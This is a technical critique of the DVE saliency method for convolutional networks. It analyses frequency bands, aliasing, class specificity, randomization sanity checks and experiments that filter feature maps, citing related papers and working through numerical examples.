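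Mallat's *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks* (2016) points out that a filter's response to a fine pattern oscillates around zero, so averaging it directly gives about zero. Taking absolute values first gives a positive average that reflects the response's strength and hardly changes when the pattern shifts. A ReLU has nearly the same effect, but the average is half as large. In the example, the response averages 0 before the ReLU and 0.5 after it, and its absolute values average 1.

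Real textures contain more than one frequency. *Classification with Invariant Scattering Representations* (Bruna and Mallat, 2011) shows that the absolute value then gives a constant plus slower waves at the differences between the original frequencies. Two overlaid patterns with 56 and 58 repeats produce a response that rises and falls twice across the photograph, which a seven-cell map can hold. So the high band can carry some information about fine detail, but only about where its strength changes. The original frequencies are lost, so patterns with 60 and 62 repeats could produce the same response.

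Trained networks do something like this, at least in their early layers. Many first-layer filters in AlexNet look like small striped patches with a definite frequency and direction. *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (Leterme, Polisano and colleagues, 2022) proves that max pooling the responses of such filters can approximate the smooth, shift-tolerant strength that Mallat describes. The approximation works for some frequencies and directions but not others, and the proof covers only the first pooling layer.

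For textures, the averages can be enough to identify the class. Bruna and Mallat used locally averaged responses of this kind to achieve what was then state-of-the-art texture classification. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, similarly assume that each texture class has characteristic statistics that can be estimated from one image. They set a network's initial weights to compute these statistics, then limit how far training can change the weights. If a classifier recognizes zebras this way, most of the evidence is in the component that a high-pass filter removes.

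### Aliasing in strides and pooling

Shrinking a feature map can turn high frequencies into low ones. *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) states the general rule that two pure waves have identical samples if their frequencies differ by a multiple of the sampling rate. If a layer keeps every second cell of a row of 14, only seven samples remain, and a wave that repeats six times across the row becomes indistinguishable from one that repeats once. Five repeats become two, four become three, and seven, a pattern that alternates from cell to cell, become a constant. The finest detail in one layer can therefore end up in the low band of the next, and no later filter can separate it from the low-frequency content that was already there.

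The standard remedy is to blur before shrinking. Most architectures still don't ensure a high enough sampling rate, according to *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025).

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) splits max pooling into two steps: taking the maximum at every position, then discarding every second result. Only the second step causes aliasing. With windows of two, the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 pools to 0, 1, 0, 1, but the same row shifted by one pixel pools to 1, 1, 1, 1. With the simple blur from the peak and plateau example, the DVE products are −0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25 for the first result and all zero for the second, so a shift that no viewer would notice erases the explanation.

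Zhang blurs between the two steps, so one pooled row becomes 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the other becomes 0.75 throughout. In a VGG network trained on small photographs without shifted copies, the strongest blur raised how often two random shifts of the same picture got the same label from 88.1% to 98.1%. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this agreement rose by at most 2.1 percentage points. Azulay and Weiss examined Zhang's remedy in a later version of *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) and found that, for pictures unlike the training photographs, a one-pixel shift still had up to a 20% chance of changing the top prediction.

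Blurring a feature map before downsampling only weakens the frequencies that would alias. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) removes them completely by taking the Fourier transform of each feature map, keeping only the lower half of the frequencies along each axis, and transforming back. In a small ResNet, this raised how often two shifted copies of a picture received the same label from 86.5% to 94.5%, with almost no change in accuracy.

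The amount of aliasing that ordinary pooling causes depends on its input. In *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023) measured average aliasing on 1,000 small photographs as 0.26 for max pooling and 0.17 for plain striding, where zero means no aliasing. Leterme and colleagues, however, found that max pooling can reduce aliasing when applied to the responses of striped filters, which is closer to what happens inside a network.

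Aliasing can also be visible in explanations. For any given image, a B-cos network acts as a single linear map, which shows how much each pixel contributes. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) traced grid patterns in these explanations to strided convolutions. The distortion is part of the network's computation rather than a display error, and replacing the strided layers removed the grid. In a ResNet-50 trained to detect pneumonia, the explanations' overlap with the annotated boxes rose from 4.7% to about 10%, but the share of positive evidence inside the boxes fell from 24% to 20–21%. The explanations became cleaner, but it's less clear that they locate the disease better.

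DVE adds some aliasing of its own when it multiplies the two bands, because multiplying two waves creates new ones at the sum and difference of their frequencies. If both bands contain a wave that repeats twice across the map, their product contains one that repeats four times, which seven cells can only show as three repeats. Enlarging the bands before multiplying them would prevent this.

### Borders, receptive fields and enlargement

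Almost half the cells in a 7 by 7 map (24 of 49) also lie on the border, where the Fourier transform's wrap-around mixes in values from the opposite side. With $\sigma=1$, the blur has a standard deviation of about 1.1 cells, or 36 pixels in the photograph, so the mixing reaches cells inside the border too.

The network has its own border effect. According to *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), every convolutional layer in VGG-16 pads its input by one cell on each side. The padding is normally zeros, which the filters can respond to as an edge, and later layers spread the effect inward. After thirteen convolutions and five poolings, each final cell depends on a square of 212 by 212 pixels, its receptive field. This square fits inside the photograph only for the centre cell, so the other 48 cells all take in some padding. The effect is probably small for most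 of them, because the outer parts of a receptive field tend to contribute little, but a contrast near the border can come from the padding rather than the scene.

Receptive fields also make it harder to tell which image detail made a cell bright. When the map is stretched to image size, the cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the area that can affect its value, so the detail may lie outside that patch.

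Horikawa, Toida and colleagues (2026) note in *AnchorUp* that stretching a map by interpolation can't recover the detail that downsampling removed. Bilinear interpolation only blurs. Bicubic interpolation gives sharper edges but overshoots beside them, so it can put a dark rim around a bright region that had none. *AnchorUp* trains a small network to supply the missing detail from the photograph itself. The network's correction outweighs the interpolated map between about 0.06 and 0.3 cycles per pixel, or periods of roughly 3 to 17 pixels. VGG-16's final map stops at 0.013 cycles per pixel, so a crisp outline in an enlarged DVE picture can't have come from that map alone. Newer vision models have grids 14 or 16 times coarser than the image, which allows seven or eight repeats across a 224-pixel photograph, compared with three for VGG-16's final map and 112 for the photograph itself.

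### Does a gradual cut preserve discriminative pixels?

Babiker and Goebel call the gradual cut of the Gaussian essential for preserving the discriminative pixels. On a seven-cell axis, it has only three waves to act on, apart from the average. With $\sigma=1$ for both bands, they get these weights:

| Repeats across the map | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period in the photograph, in pixels | none | 224 | 112 | 75 |
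| Weight in the low band | 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Weight in the high band | 0 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Low weight times high weight | 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Stripes 20 pixels apart aren't among these waves, so the filter's shape can't affect whether they are kept. The bottom row gives each wave's weight in the sum of DVE's products. The wave that spans the entire photograph has the largest weight and the highest-frequency wave has the smallest, which is odd for a method meant to pick out fine evidence.

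Smooth filters reduce ringing. When Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper shrank a photograph of a zebra with FrequencyLowCut pooling, which cuts off high frequencies abruptly, ripples repeated the lines around its head. The ripples disappeared when they faded the spectrum out with a Hamming window, a smooth curve that falls to nearly zero at the edges. A DVE map made with an abrupt filter could contain similar ripples, which a reader might mistake for evidence.

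But the same experiments give little reason to think that an abrupt cut destroys the information that identifies the class. In four networks trained to classify small photographs, switching from the abrupt cut to the smooth one changed accuracy by 0 to 0.28 percentage points. The comparison is indirect, because these networks were trained with their filters in place and could adapt to them, whereas DVE filters a network that is already trained.

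For the earlier row with a response of 8 on a background of 1, the Gaussian split gives a product of 15.8 at the peak, and an abrupt cut after two repeats gives 12.0. Both put the maximum in the same cell, with negative values on either side.

A better argument for the gradual cut, which Babiker and Goebel don't make, is that it lets the two bands overlap. If both bands use the same abrupt cut, they share no frequencies, and their products add up to exactly zero over every feature map. In the example, 12.0 at the peak cancels −12.0 elsewhere. With overlapping Gaussian bands, the total is 5.1. The smooth filter therefore helps DVE's multiplication, but this benefit doesn't depend on the class.

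Either filter treats a feature map that counts against "zebra" the same way as one that counts for it. Testing the claim would require making DVE maps with both kinds of filter, covering the pixels each map marks, and comparing how far the class score falls. Babiker and Goebel show no map made with an abrupt filter.

### Using an earlier layer

An obvious way to get more detail is to take the feature maps from an earlier pooling layer. The table follows from VGG-16's layout.

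| Pooling layer | Cells across | Most repeats | Shortest period, in pixels | Receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 112 | 56 | 4 | 6 |
| Second | 56 | 28 | 8 | 16 |
| Third | 28 | 14 | 16 | 44 |
| Fourth | 14 | 7 | 32 | 100 |
| Fifth | 7 | 3 | 75 | 212 |

At the first pooling layer, the high band can hold real image detail, a bright cell corresponds to a small patch, and only 3.5% of the cells lie on the border. The stripes in the worked example would still be visible, because after one pooling the row alternates between 0 and 2.

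The division between the bands depends on the unit of $\sigma$, which Babiker and Goebel don't give. If $\sigma$ counts repeats per map, the blur spans the same 36 pixels of the photograph at every layer, and all the added detail goes into the high band. If the blur instead has a fixed width in cells, it spans about 2 pixels at the first pooling layer and 36 at the last. The same network would produce very different pictures under these two choices.

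This also affects how to read Babiker and Goebel's sequence of maps through the layers, in which they saw irrelevant information drop out. Some of it must drop out because the grid gets coarser, just as a photograph shrunk five times loses background detail whether or not that detail is relevant.

Maps from an earlier layer are less closely tied to the class. DVE uses no class weights, so any class specificity in its maps must come from the features themselves, and early features respond to edges and simple patterns of every kind. A DVE map at the first pooling layer could show a zebra's individual stripes, but it would show a deckchair's stripes just as readily, because eleven of the thirteen convolutional layers come after that point.

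## Which band determines the class score?

In a network that ends in global average pooling, the low band alone determines the class scores. Replacing every final feature map with its low band leaves all 1,000 scores unchanged, while using only the high band gives every photograph the same scores. VGG-16 doesn't end in global average pooling, so both bands can affect its scores. DVE can't reflect this difference because its formula leaves out everything after the last pooling layer.

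### Average pooling keeps one coefficient

In a ResNet, the average of map $k$ is $F_k(0,0)/Z$. With $b_c$ for the constant that the earlier formula left out, the class score is

$$S_c=b_c+\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{F_k(0,0)}{Z}.$$

No other Fourier coefficient appears. Since the low band keeps each map's average and the high band averages to zero, scoring each band on its own gives

$$S_c(\text{low})=b_c+\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{F_k(0,0)}{Z}=S_c,\qquad S_c(\text{high})=b_c .$$

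This holds for a Gaussian of any width, even one so narrow that it flattens each map to its average, and for DVE's pair of Gaussians with different widths.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove the same fact in *FcaNet* for the discrete cosine transform, the relative of the Fourier transform used in JPEG files. Average pooling is proportional to the lowest-frequency component and discards the rest. They thought the rest might be useful and tested this in channel attention, a small module that computes a scaling factor for each feature map, normally from the maps' averages. They added such modules to a trained ResNet-50 and replaced the average with one of 49 frequencies at a time. After 20 more epochs of training, accuracy was 76.69% with the lowest frequency and 75.72% with the highest. The other 47 frequencies all gave accuracies within half a percentage point of the lowest frequency's.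 The higher frequencies may well carry usable information, although the gaps would also be small if the module contributed little at any frequency. The final layer of these networks still used only averages.

Which band determines the class score depends on the pooling, so two networks can classify about equally well and still differ in which band their final layer depends on. Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of GoogLeNet with global max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each map. Its top-1 error was 35.6%, compared with 35.0% for average pooling. For the earlier row with a response of 8 on a background of 1, max pooling would return 8 for the original, 3.51 for the low band and 4.49 for the high band, so neither band alone would preserve the score.

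### Position without influence on the score

Average pooling gives the same result wherever a response occurs. Moving the 8 to another cell leaves the average at 2 and changes only the alignment of the other waves. A CAM that kept only the zero-frequency component of each map would have the same value in every cell, so all of a CAM's information about position comes from frequencies that the final layer discards.

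An individual cell still affects the score. Lowering the 8 to the background value of 1 lowers the average from 2 to 1, wherever the 8 was. The class score is a sum over cells, so each cell contributes to it, and the other frequencies are needed to show which cells have large contributions.

The result also doesn't extend to earlier layers. In the stripe example, brightnesses of 0, 1, 2, 1 produced responses of −2, 0, 2, 0, which averaged 0.5 after the ReLU. If we low-pass filter the stripes first, they become a constant 1, so the responses and their average after the ReLU are all 0. The high band of the stripes, −1, 0, 1, 0, gives the full 0.5 on its own, so it determines the average that reaches the final layer. Even in a ResNet's last block, the result holds only if the filtering comes after the final ReLU.

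### VGG-16 weighs every position

In VGG-16, position does affect the score. If $W_{jk}(x,y)$ is the weight that unit $j$ of the first fully connected layer gives to one cell of map $k$, the unit computes

$$z_j=b_j+\sum_{k,x,y}W_{jk}(x,y)\,L_k(x,y)+\sum_{k,x,y}W_{jk}(x,y)\,H_k(x,y).$$

The low and high bands add up exactly to the original feature map if both use the same Gaussian. Because each high band averages to zero, adding a constant to all 49 of a map's weights wouldn't change the high band's contribution. That contribution therefore depends on how a unit's weights differ between positions. If the weights were equal across each map, VGG-16's first fully connected layer would behave like average pooling, and the high band would contribute nothing.

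The ReLU that follows ends this additivity. Suppose a unit with no constant gets 3 from the low band and −2 from the high band. Its output is 1, but the low band alone would give 3 and the high band alone 0, which add up to 3. One could credit the bands with 3 and −2, because the unit is active and passes both on. Or one could average over the two orders of adding the bands, as the Shapley value from game theory does, and get 2 and −1. Both pairs add up to 1, but the first describes the network with its active units held fixed, and the second describes what happens when a band is added or removed. VGG-16's class score comes after thousands of units and two more layers, so there is no single correct way to divide it between the bands.

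Anyone who wants the exact result can use the VGG network that Zhou and colleagues retrained with average pooling. Its final maps are also finer, with 14 by 14 cells.

### Two class-specific maps that add up

With average pooling, a CAM splits into two parts:

$$M_c=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c L_k}_{\text{low-band CAM}}+\underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c H_k}_{\text{high-band CAM}} .$$

The low-band part averages to the class score (without $b_c$), and the high-band part averages to zero. Filtering and weighting are linear, so their order doesn't matter. The low-band CAM is therefore a blurred copy of the finished CAM, and filtering the feature maps one by one has no advantage.

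For example, a network with only two feature maps, one for stripes and one for lamps, might classify a photograph of a zebra near a street lamp. The class "zebra" has a weight of 6 for stripes and −1 for lamps, and "traffic light" has −1 for stripes and 1 for lamps. Each low band uses the simple blur from the peak and plateau example.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
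| Stripe map | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lamp map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Zebra CAM | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Zebra CAM, low band | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Zebra CAM, high band | −6 | 12 | −6 | 0 | 2 | −4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-light CAM | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| DVE product, summed over both maps | −1 | 4 | −1 | 0 | −4 | 16 | −4 | 0 | 1.25 |

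The network predicts "zebra" because of the stripes, with a score of 2 against 0.5 for "traffic light". Removing the stripes lowers the zebra score to −1, while removing the lamp raises it to 3. Yet DVE makes the lamp four times as bright as the stripes, so the brightest cell in its map marks evidence against the predicted class.

The DVE values can't be read as shares of the score, because their average of 1.25 matches neither class score, they grow quadratically while the scores don't, and their sign doesn't depend on the class. The high-band CAM also needs careful interpretation, because it has a value of +2 on either side of the lamp, where neither feature map responds. Those cells are positive because they are less unfavourable to "zebra" than their surroundings.

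### One map for every class

If we ask about "traffic light" in this example, the DVE map is the same, and now it looks right. The map stays the same because no step in Babiker and Goebel's equations uses a class weight. The band product contains only feature maps and Gaussians, the noise correction contains only the result $S$, and targeted DVE filters $S$ again.

Babiker and Goebel assume that the feature maps "contain some relevant information about class $y_i$". They do, but VGG-16 computes all 1,000 class scores from the same 25,088 numbers, so the maps also contain information about the other 999 classes, and DVE can't separate it. This matters most for debugging, the use Babiker and Goebel had in mind. Their examples include wrong predictions such as "warplane" and "letter opener", and DVE produces the same map for each of these as for the correct label. The map may show that the network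 responded to an odd part of the picture, but it can't show why the wrong label scored higher than the correct one.

Class weights don't guarantee that maps will differ by class. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, made maps for a network's two highest-scoring classes on the same image and compared the brightest 5% of pixels. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. Across five CAM-type methods, four convolutional architectures and two datasets, most methods failed to distinguish the classes, even when the classes had little in common. Some overlap is legitimate, since a network may use the same ears to recognize a terrier and a poodle. But a CAM-type method can at least produce different maps, whereas DVE's overlap would be 100% on every image. Zhou and colleagues, for example, found that the map for "dome" highlighted the round top of a building and the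 map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below.

### Randomizing the network's parameters

A more general check tests whether an explanation depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers and compared the attribution maps before and after. In the cascading version, they randomized the network progressively from the output layer down to the input, in 17 blocks for Inception v3. In the independent version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact. A map that stays the same can't help with a task that depends on the parameters, such as finding why a model fails.

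Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed even when every layer was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that simple gradients and Grad-CAM pass the test, although this depends partly on the similarity measure. Under the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the methods that failed.

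For DVE, part of the result can be worked out without an experiment. The cascade would begin with VGG-16's three fully connected layers, which hold about 124 million of the network's 138 million parameters. Randomizing them would reduce the classifier to guessing among 1,000 labels, but the DVE map could not change until the randomization reached the convolutional layers.

Later criticism of the test does little to help DVE. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a faithful map should often change only a little when the upper layers become random, because strong activations from the intact lower layers tend to dominate whatever comes after them. By their formula, if two groups contain the same number of activations but those in one are at least ten times as large, random weights give the weaker group the larger contribution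 only about 3% of the time. They also prove that pure noise gets excellent scores, because two noisy maps are never alike. They therefore recommend the test only to check whether randomization has any effect, and DVE fails that check for the fully connected layers.

One finding by Binder and colleagues supports DVE's general approach. When they replaced the brightest regions with blurred copies, guided backpropagation predicted the drop in the network's output much better than plain gradients did, although it does worse on the randomization test. A map can be nearly insensitive to a network's parameters and still find pixels that matter, because strong features in a trained network are often important ones.

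The revised tests would be worse at exposing DVE's particular weakness. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, recommend randomizing from the bottom up, or all layers at once, so that no features stay intact. One of their two new versions averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. The other measures how much more complex the map becomes after full randomization, instead of comparing maps. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) also randomizes all weights at once, and adds a control that compares random networks with each other. *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps the cascade but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, and reports similarity after the last step. Testing whether a method uses the classifier requires randomizing the classifier alone, but all of these procedures change the convolutional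 layers before assessing the maps, so DVE's map would change too and DVE might well pass.

Another test would use pictures with two objects, only one of which determines the label. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses such pictures to compare a network trained to name a shape with one trained to name a digit. To test DVE this way, the two networks should share their convolutional layers and differ only in the layers after them. The correct maps would then highlight different objects, but DVE would give the same map for both networks.

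### When features alone may be enough

A defender of DVE could reply that many photographs contain one dominant object. In those photographs, the network's strongest features respond to that object and the predicted class is its name, so a map of the features will find it without class weights. The evidence for this comes from *Eigen-CAM* (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020), whose method also ignores the class. It takes the first principal component of the final feature maps, the single pattern that best captures what the maps have in common. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin drew boxes around the bright regions on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and compared them with the annotated boxes.

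| Localization error, % | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 47.67 | 46.28 | 55.07 | 55.26 |
| CAM | 57.20 | 60.09 | 55.37 | 48.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51 | 74.26 | 75.29 | 64.84 |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Bany Muhammad and Yeasin scored Eigen-CAM on all the photographs and the other methods only on those that the network classified correctly. Still, a map made without class information can evidently locate objects about as well as one made with it, at least when most photographs have one main subject.

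Locating the object is a different task from explaining the label, as two other examples in the same paper show. VGG-16 labelled one photograph "dogsled" with a probability of 0.543 and gave "collie" 0.133. Eigen-CAM highlighted the collie, which helps to find the dog but doesn't explain "dogsled". Bany Muhammad and Yeasin also altered photographs imperceptibly so that VGG-16 changed its label. Grad-CAM's maps changed and Eigen-CAM's stayed almost identical. They count this as robustness, but it is a failure for someone who wants to know why the label changed. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) states that Eigen-CAM does not reflect the contribution to the class prediction.

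Eigen-CAM's results also don't apply to DVE. Eigen-CAM is a weighted sum of feature maps, so a broad, even response stays broad, whereas DVE's product keeps only the edges of that response. Drawing a box around a large object should therefore be harder with DVE, though Babiker and Goebel didn't test this.

### Adding class weights

The simplest repair would multiply each map's band product by a class weight before adding it up:

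$$S^c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c\,L_k(x,y)\,H_k(x,y).$$

In the zebra example this gives −6, 24, −6, 0, 4, −16, 4, 0. The stripes are now the brightest cell, and the lamp correctly counts against "zebra". But the cells on either side of the lamp get +4, because a negative weight multiplies a negative product. Setting negative products to zero before applying the weights removes this error. The weighted product then highlights the right places, but the squaring still exaggerates the influence of the map with the larger values. The lamp gets −16 where the CAM has −8, while the stripes get 24 in both.

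Filtering the CAM without taking the product avoids both problems. It gives the two class-specific maps described above, which have the right signs and, with average pooling, add up to the score.

VGG-16 has no ready-made weights for its final maps, and the companion method's KL weights can't supply them because they cancel. Grad-CAM's averaged gradients would work as weights. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* describes two ways to get weights without gradients. Ablation-CAM replaces one feature map at a time with zeros or its average and measures how much the class score changes. Score-CAM masks the photograph with each feature map and uses the class score of the masked photograph as the weight, which takes 512 extra passes through the whole network for VGG-16. The gradients take far less computation because they need only one backward pass through the three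 fully connected layers, so DVE could have included the class without losing much speed.

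## What is lost when one band of the features is removed?

The loss of accuracy depends largely on whether the network was trained with the filter in place. Classifiers that discard high frequencies throughout training usually lose little accuracy, and some gain a point or two. When researchers insert a low-pass filter into an already trained network, the loss ranges from under 1% to 100%. DVE is applied to trained networks, so the second kind of experiment seems more relevant to it, but the results are much harder to interpret.

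### Missing information or unfamiliar input

If a unit in a later layer subtracts 5 from its input and then applies a ReLU, the earlier row with a response of 8 on a background of 1 makes it output 3 at the peak and 0 elsewhere. In the row's low band the peak is only 3.51, so the unit outputs 0 everywhere, as if there had been no response. The blurred row still contains evidence of the response, since every cell would otherwise be 1, and a unit that subtracted 2 would give a positive output at the peak. The blur preserved this information but lowered the peak below the first unit's threshold, and training with the blur in place could have lowered that threshold.

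*The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (2025) filters the learned kernels of ImageNet classifiers, not their feature maps, by writing each kernel as a sum of cosine patterns and keeping only the lowest frequencies. Accuracy falls significantly at first, but a little fine-tuning of the remaining coefficients brings it close to the original network's. Most of the initial drop therefore came from the mismatch between the cut kernels and the rest of the network.

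If a network trained without high frequencies classifies well, the remaining frequencies are sufficient for the task, but an ordinary network may still rely on the high ones. In *Band-limited Training and Inference for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic, Paparrizos and colleagues (2019) restricted the spectra of both filters and data during training to save memory. Accuracy stayed high, and their results suggest that the networks learned to use the lower frequencies. The restricted networks may therefore have found different evidence from what an ordinary network uses.

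### Blurring a traffic-sign classifier

In *BlurNet*, Raju and Lipasti (2019) tried to protect a traffic-sign classifier from black and white stickers designed to make it misread stop signs. The network has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and sorts signs into 18 classes. They blurred either the photograph or the first layer's feature maps, without changing the network's weights. They tested each version on 40 stop signs, with and without stickers computed for the original network.

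| What they blurred | Stop signs recognized, % | Predictions changed by the sticker, % |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 90 |
| Photograph, 3 by 3 window | 100 | 87.5 |
| Photograph, 5 by 5 window | 100 | 67.5 |
| First-layer maps, 3 by 3 window | 100 | 65 |
| First-layer maps, 5 by 5 window | 87.5 | 17.5 |

Under the strongest blur, the network no longer recognized 5 of the 40 signs. The test is lenient because a network that labeled every photograph "stop" would score 100%. Raju and Lipasti note that blurring also lowered the network's confidence, which accuracy doesn't measure.

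The last column is more informative about evidence because we know that the sticker's pixels decided the label. The network classifies most of these signs correctly without the sticker and incorrectly with it. The stickers caused sharp spikes in the first layer's maps, and flattening the spikes removed most of the stickers' effect. So for these images, much of the evidence for the wrong label was in the high band. But such evidence can also be in the low band. When Raju and Lipasti restricted the stickers to low frequencies and attacked a network trained with a 5 by 5 blur, the success rate for the most vulnerable target label rose from 47.5% to 75%.

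The same window has a greater effect on the feature maps than on the photograph. Blurring and convolution are both linear and can be done in either order, so the two results would be identical except at the borders if the layer had no ReLU and skipped no positions. A ReLU breaks this equivalence. If the layer also skips positions, five cells of its output span more than five pixels of the photograph, so the blur is stronger.

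Raju and Lipasti also tried blurring higher layers and found that this reduced accuracy, though they give no figures. They attribute the drop to higher layers naturally containing more high-frequency information, and support this with spectra of second-layer maps, in which high frequencies are nearly as strong as low ones. This may be right, but the classifier doesn't necessarily use a component just because it is strong, and unfamiliar input would also reduce accuracy.

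Raju and Lipasti trained networks with a blur after the first layer. The blur's weights could change during training, but a penalty kept them similar to each other. These networks reached 86.3% to 87% accuracy on the full test set, compared with 91% for the original, so some accuracy was still lost after training. The networks are small, and they didn't repeat the experiment for the higher layers, where it would have helped most.

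### Filtering three segmentation networks

*Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation* (Kashyap, 2026) is the most systematic test of filters added after training. A segmentation network labels every pixel instead of the whole image. Kashyap tested a convolutional network (ResNet50-UNet), a transformer (Swin-UNETR), which relates distant parts of an image through attention, and a state-space model (VM-UNet), which processes the image as sequences. One set of these models outlined polyps in 62 colonoscopy test images, and another outlined skin lesions in 260 test images.

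Kashyap applied a low-pass filter with an abrupt, circular boundary to the feature maps at each stage of the network, using a normalized cut-off of 0.25 for the main results. The Dice score measures how well the predicted and annotated regions match. It is twice the area they share divided by the sum of their areas, and ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

| Loss of Dice score, % | Polyps, features filtered | Polyps, photograph filtered | Skin lesions, features filtered |
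|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 100 | 20.0 | 9.4 |
| State-space model | 73.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 |
| Transformer | 30.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

On polyps, the convolutional network's score fell from 0.960 to 0.000. A network that labelled every pixel "polyp", regardless of the image, would score above zero, so the drop looks more like a breakdown of the network than the loss of some evidence.

Before filtering, Kashyap measured the share of energy in the highest frequencies of the 16 by 16 feature maps. For polyps, it was 7.1% in the convolutional network, 10.2% in the state-space model and 10.7% in the transformer. The convolutional network had the least high-frequency energy to lose, yet it lost the most accuracy when that energy was removed. A network that rarely produces high frequencies may depend heavily on the few it has, or the later layers of the transformer may tolerate the change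 better. Three networks are too few to tell, and the pattern holds only partly for skin lesions, where the convolutional network again had less high-frequency energy than the state-space model but lost slightly less accuracy.

Kashyap concludes that robustness to filtered photographs doesn't carry over to filtered features. The results support this, but the two filters aren't fully comparable, even though they share a cut-off of 0.25. If 0.25 means repeats per cell, filtering the photograph keeps patterns at least four pixels long. On an 8 by 8 feature map made from a 256-pixel photograph, each cell corresponds to 32 pixels, so the filter keeps only patterns at least 128 pixels long. Features are also filtered at many stages, so the damage can accumulate.

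A better comparison keeps the feature filter fixed and changes the training. When Kashyap trained the state-space model on photographs with altered spectra, its loss from filtering the photographs fell from 6.2% to 1.1%, but its loss from filtering the features stayed at 73.2%. Training on altered photographs did not help the network handle filtered features, which were not part of its training.

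Filtering one stage at a time gives some idea of where networks are sensitive. For polyps, the convolutional network was most sensitive at the second of the four blocks in its encoder, which compresses the image into features. Filtering that block alone lowered the Dice score by 0.537. The state-space model was also most sensitive at its second encoder stage, where the score dropped by 0.190. For skin lesions, the largest drops were only 0.040, at the convolutional network's third block, and 0.0104, at the state-space model's first stage. Sensitivity didn't simply increase with depth, so it is risky to apply a result from one layer to another. The drops for the two architectures aren't comparable because their stages cover different fractions of the network.

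The contrast between polyps and skin lesions is large and statistically clear for all three architectures, but the confidence intervals account only for the choice of test images. Kashyap trained each model once, so variation between training runs is unknown. The state-space model also had different implementations for polyps and skin lesions, and the convolutional network scaled its input differently for the two datasets. Any of this could contribute to the contrast. Segmentation also requires placing a boundary precisely, while a classifier can often name an object without doing so.

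Accuracy can fall much less when the filtering is gentler. *Memory-Efficient CNN Accelerator Based on Interlayer Feature Map Compression* (2021) compresses feature maps much as JPEG compresses photographs, storing high frequencies in 8 by 8 blocks more coarsely than low ones, and reports negligible loss of accuracy. *Transform-Based Feature Map Compression for CNN Inference* (2021) uses a similar transform but warns against cutting high frequencies "blindly", because feature maps differ from photographs in their frequency content. It applies the transform to earlier layers, and in later layers, where most values are zero, it stores the values with fewer bits instead.

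### Training without the high band

In most experiments of the other kind, the filter is part of the step that shrinks the feature maps. It removes the frequencies that the smaller map can't represent. Comparing it with ordinary pooling therefore tests two changes at once, the loss of fine detail and the reduction of aliasing.

Rippel, Snoek and Adams (2015) introduced spectral pooling in *Spectral Representations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Like the later FrequencyLowCut pooling, it crops a feature map's spectrum, but it can shrink the map by any amount. They expected the cropping to do little damage because natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, while the high frequencies tend to contain noise.

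On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the test error was 8.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was 31.6%. The paper's text calls these figures "classification rates", but its table shows they are errors. The best earlier results in the comparison were 9.78% and 34.57%. The earlier networks had different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pooling.

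Rippel and colleagues used an automatic search to set how much of each axis a pooling layer keeps, within a range of 25% to 85%. The search selected the maximum, which suggests that discarding frequencies quickly was harmful, although a larger map also gives later layers more cells to work with. The researchers also reduced the network's resolution at random throughout training, sometimes to a small fraction of the available frequencies, which allowed it to learn to classify under those conditions.

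FrequencyLowCut pooling gives a closer comparison. Grabinski and colleagues report that a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 reaches 94.66% accuracy with this pooling and 95.08% with ordinary downsampling, though a second table in the same paper lists the ordinary network at 94.78%. Removing the high frequencies therefore lowers accuracy by 0.42 or 0.12 percentage points, depending on the baseline, and the two baselines differ by 0.30 points, which is about as large as the effect.

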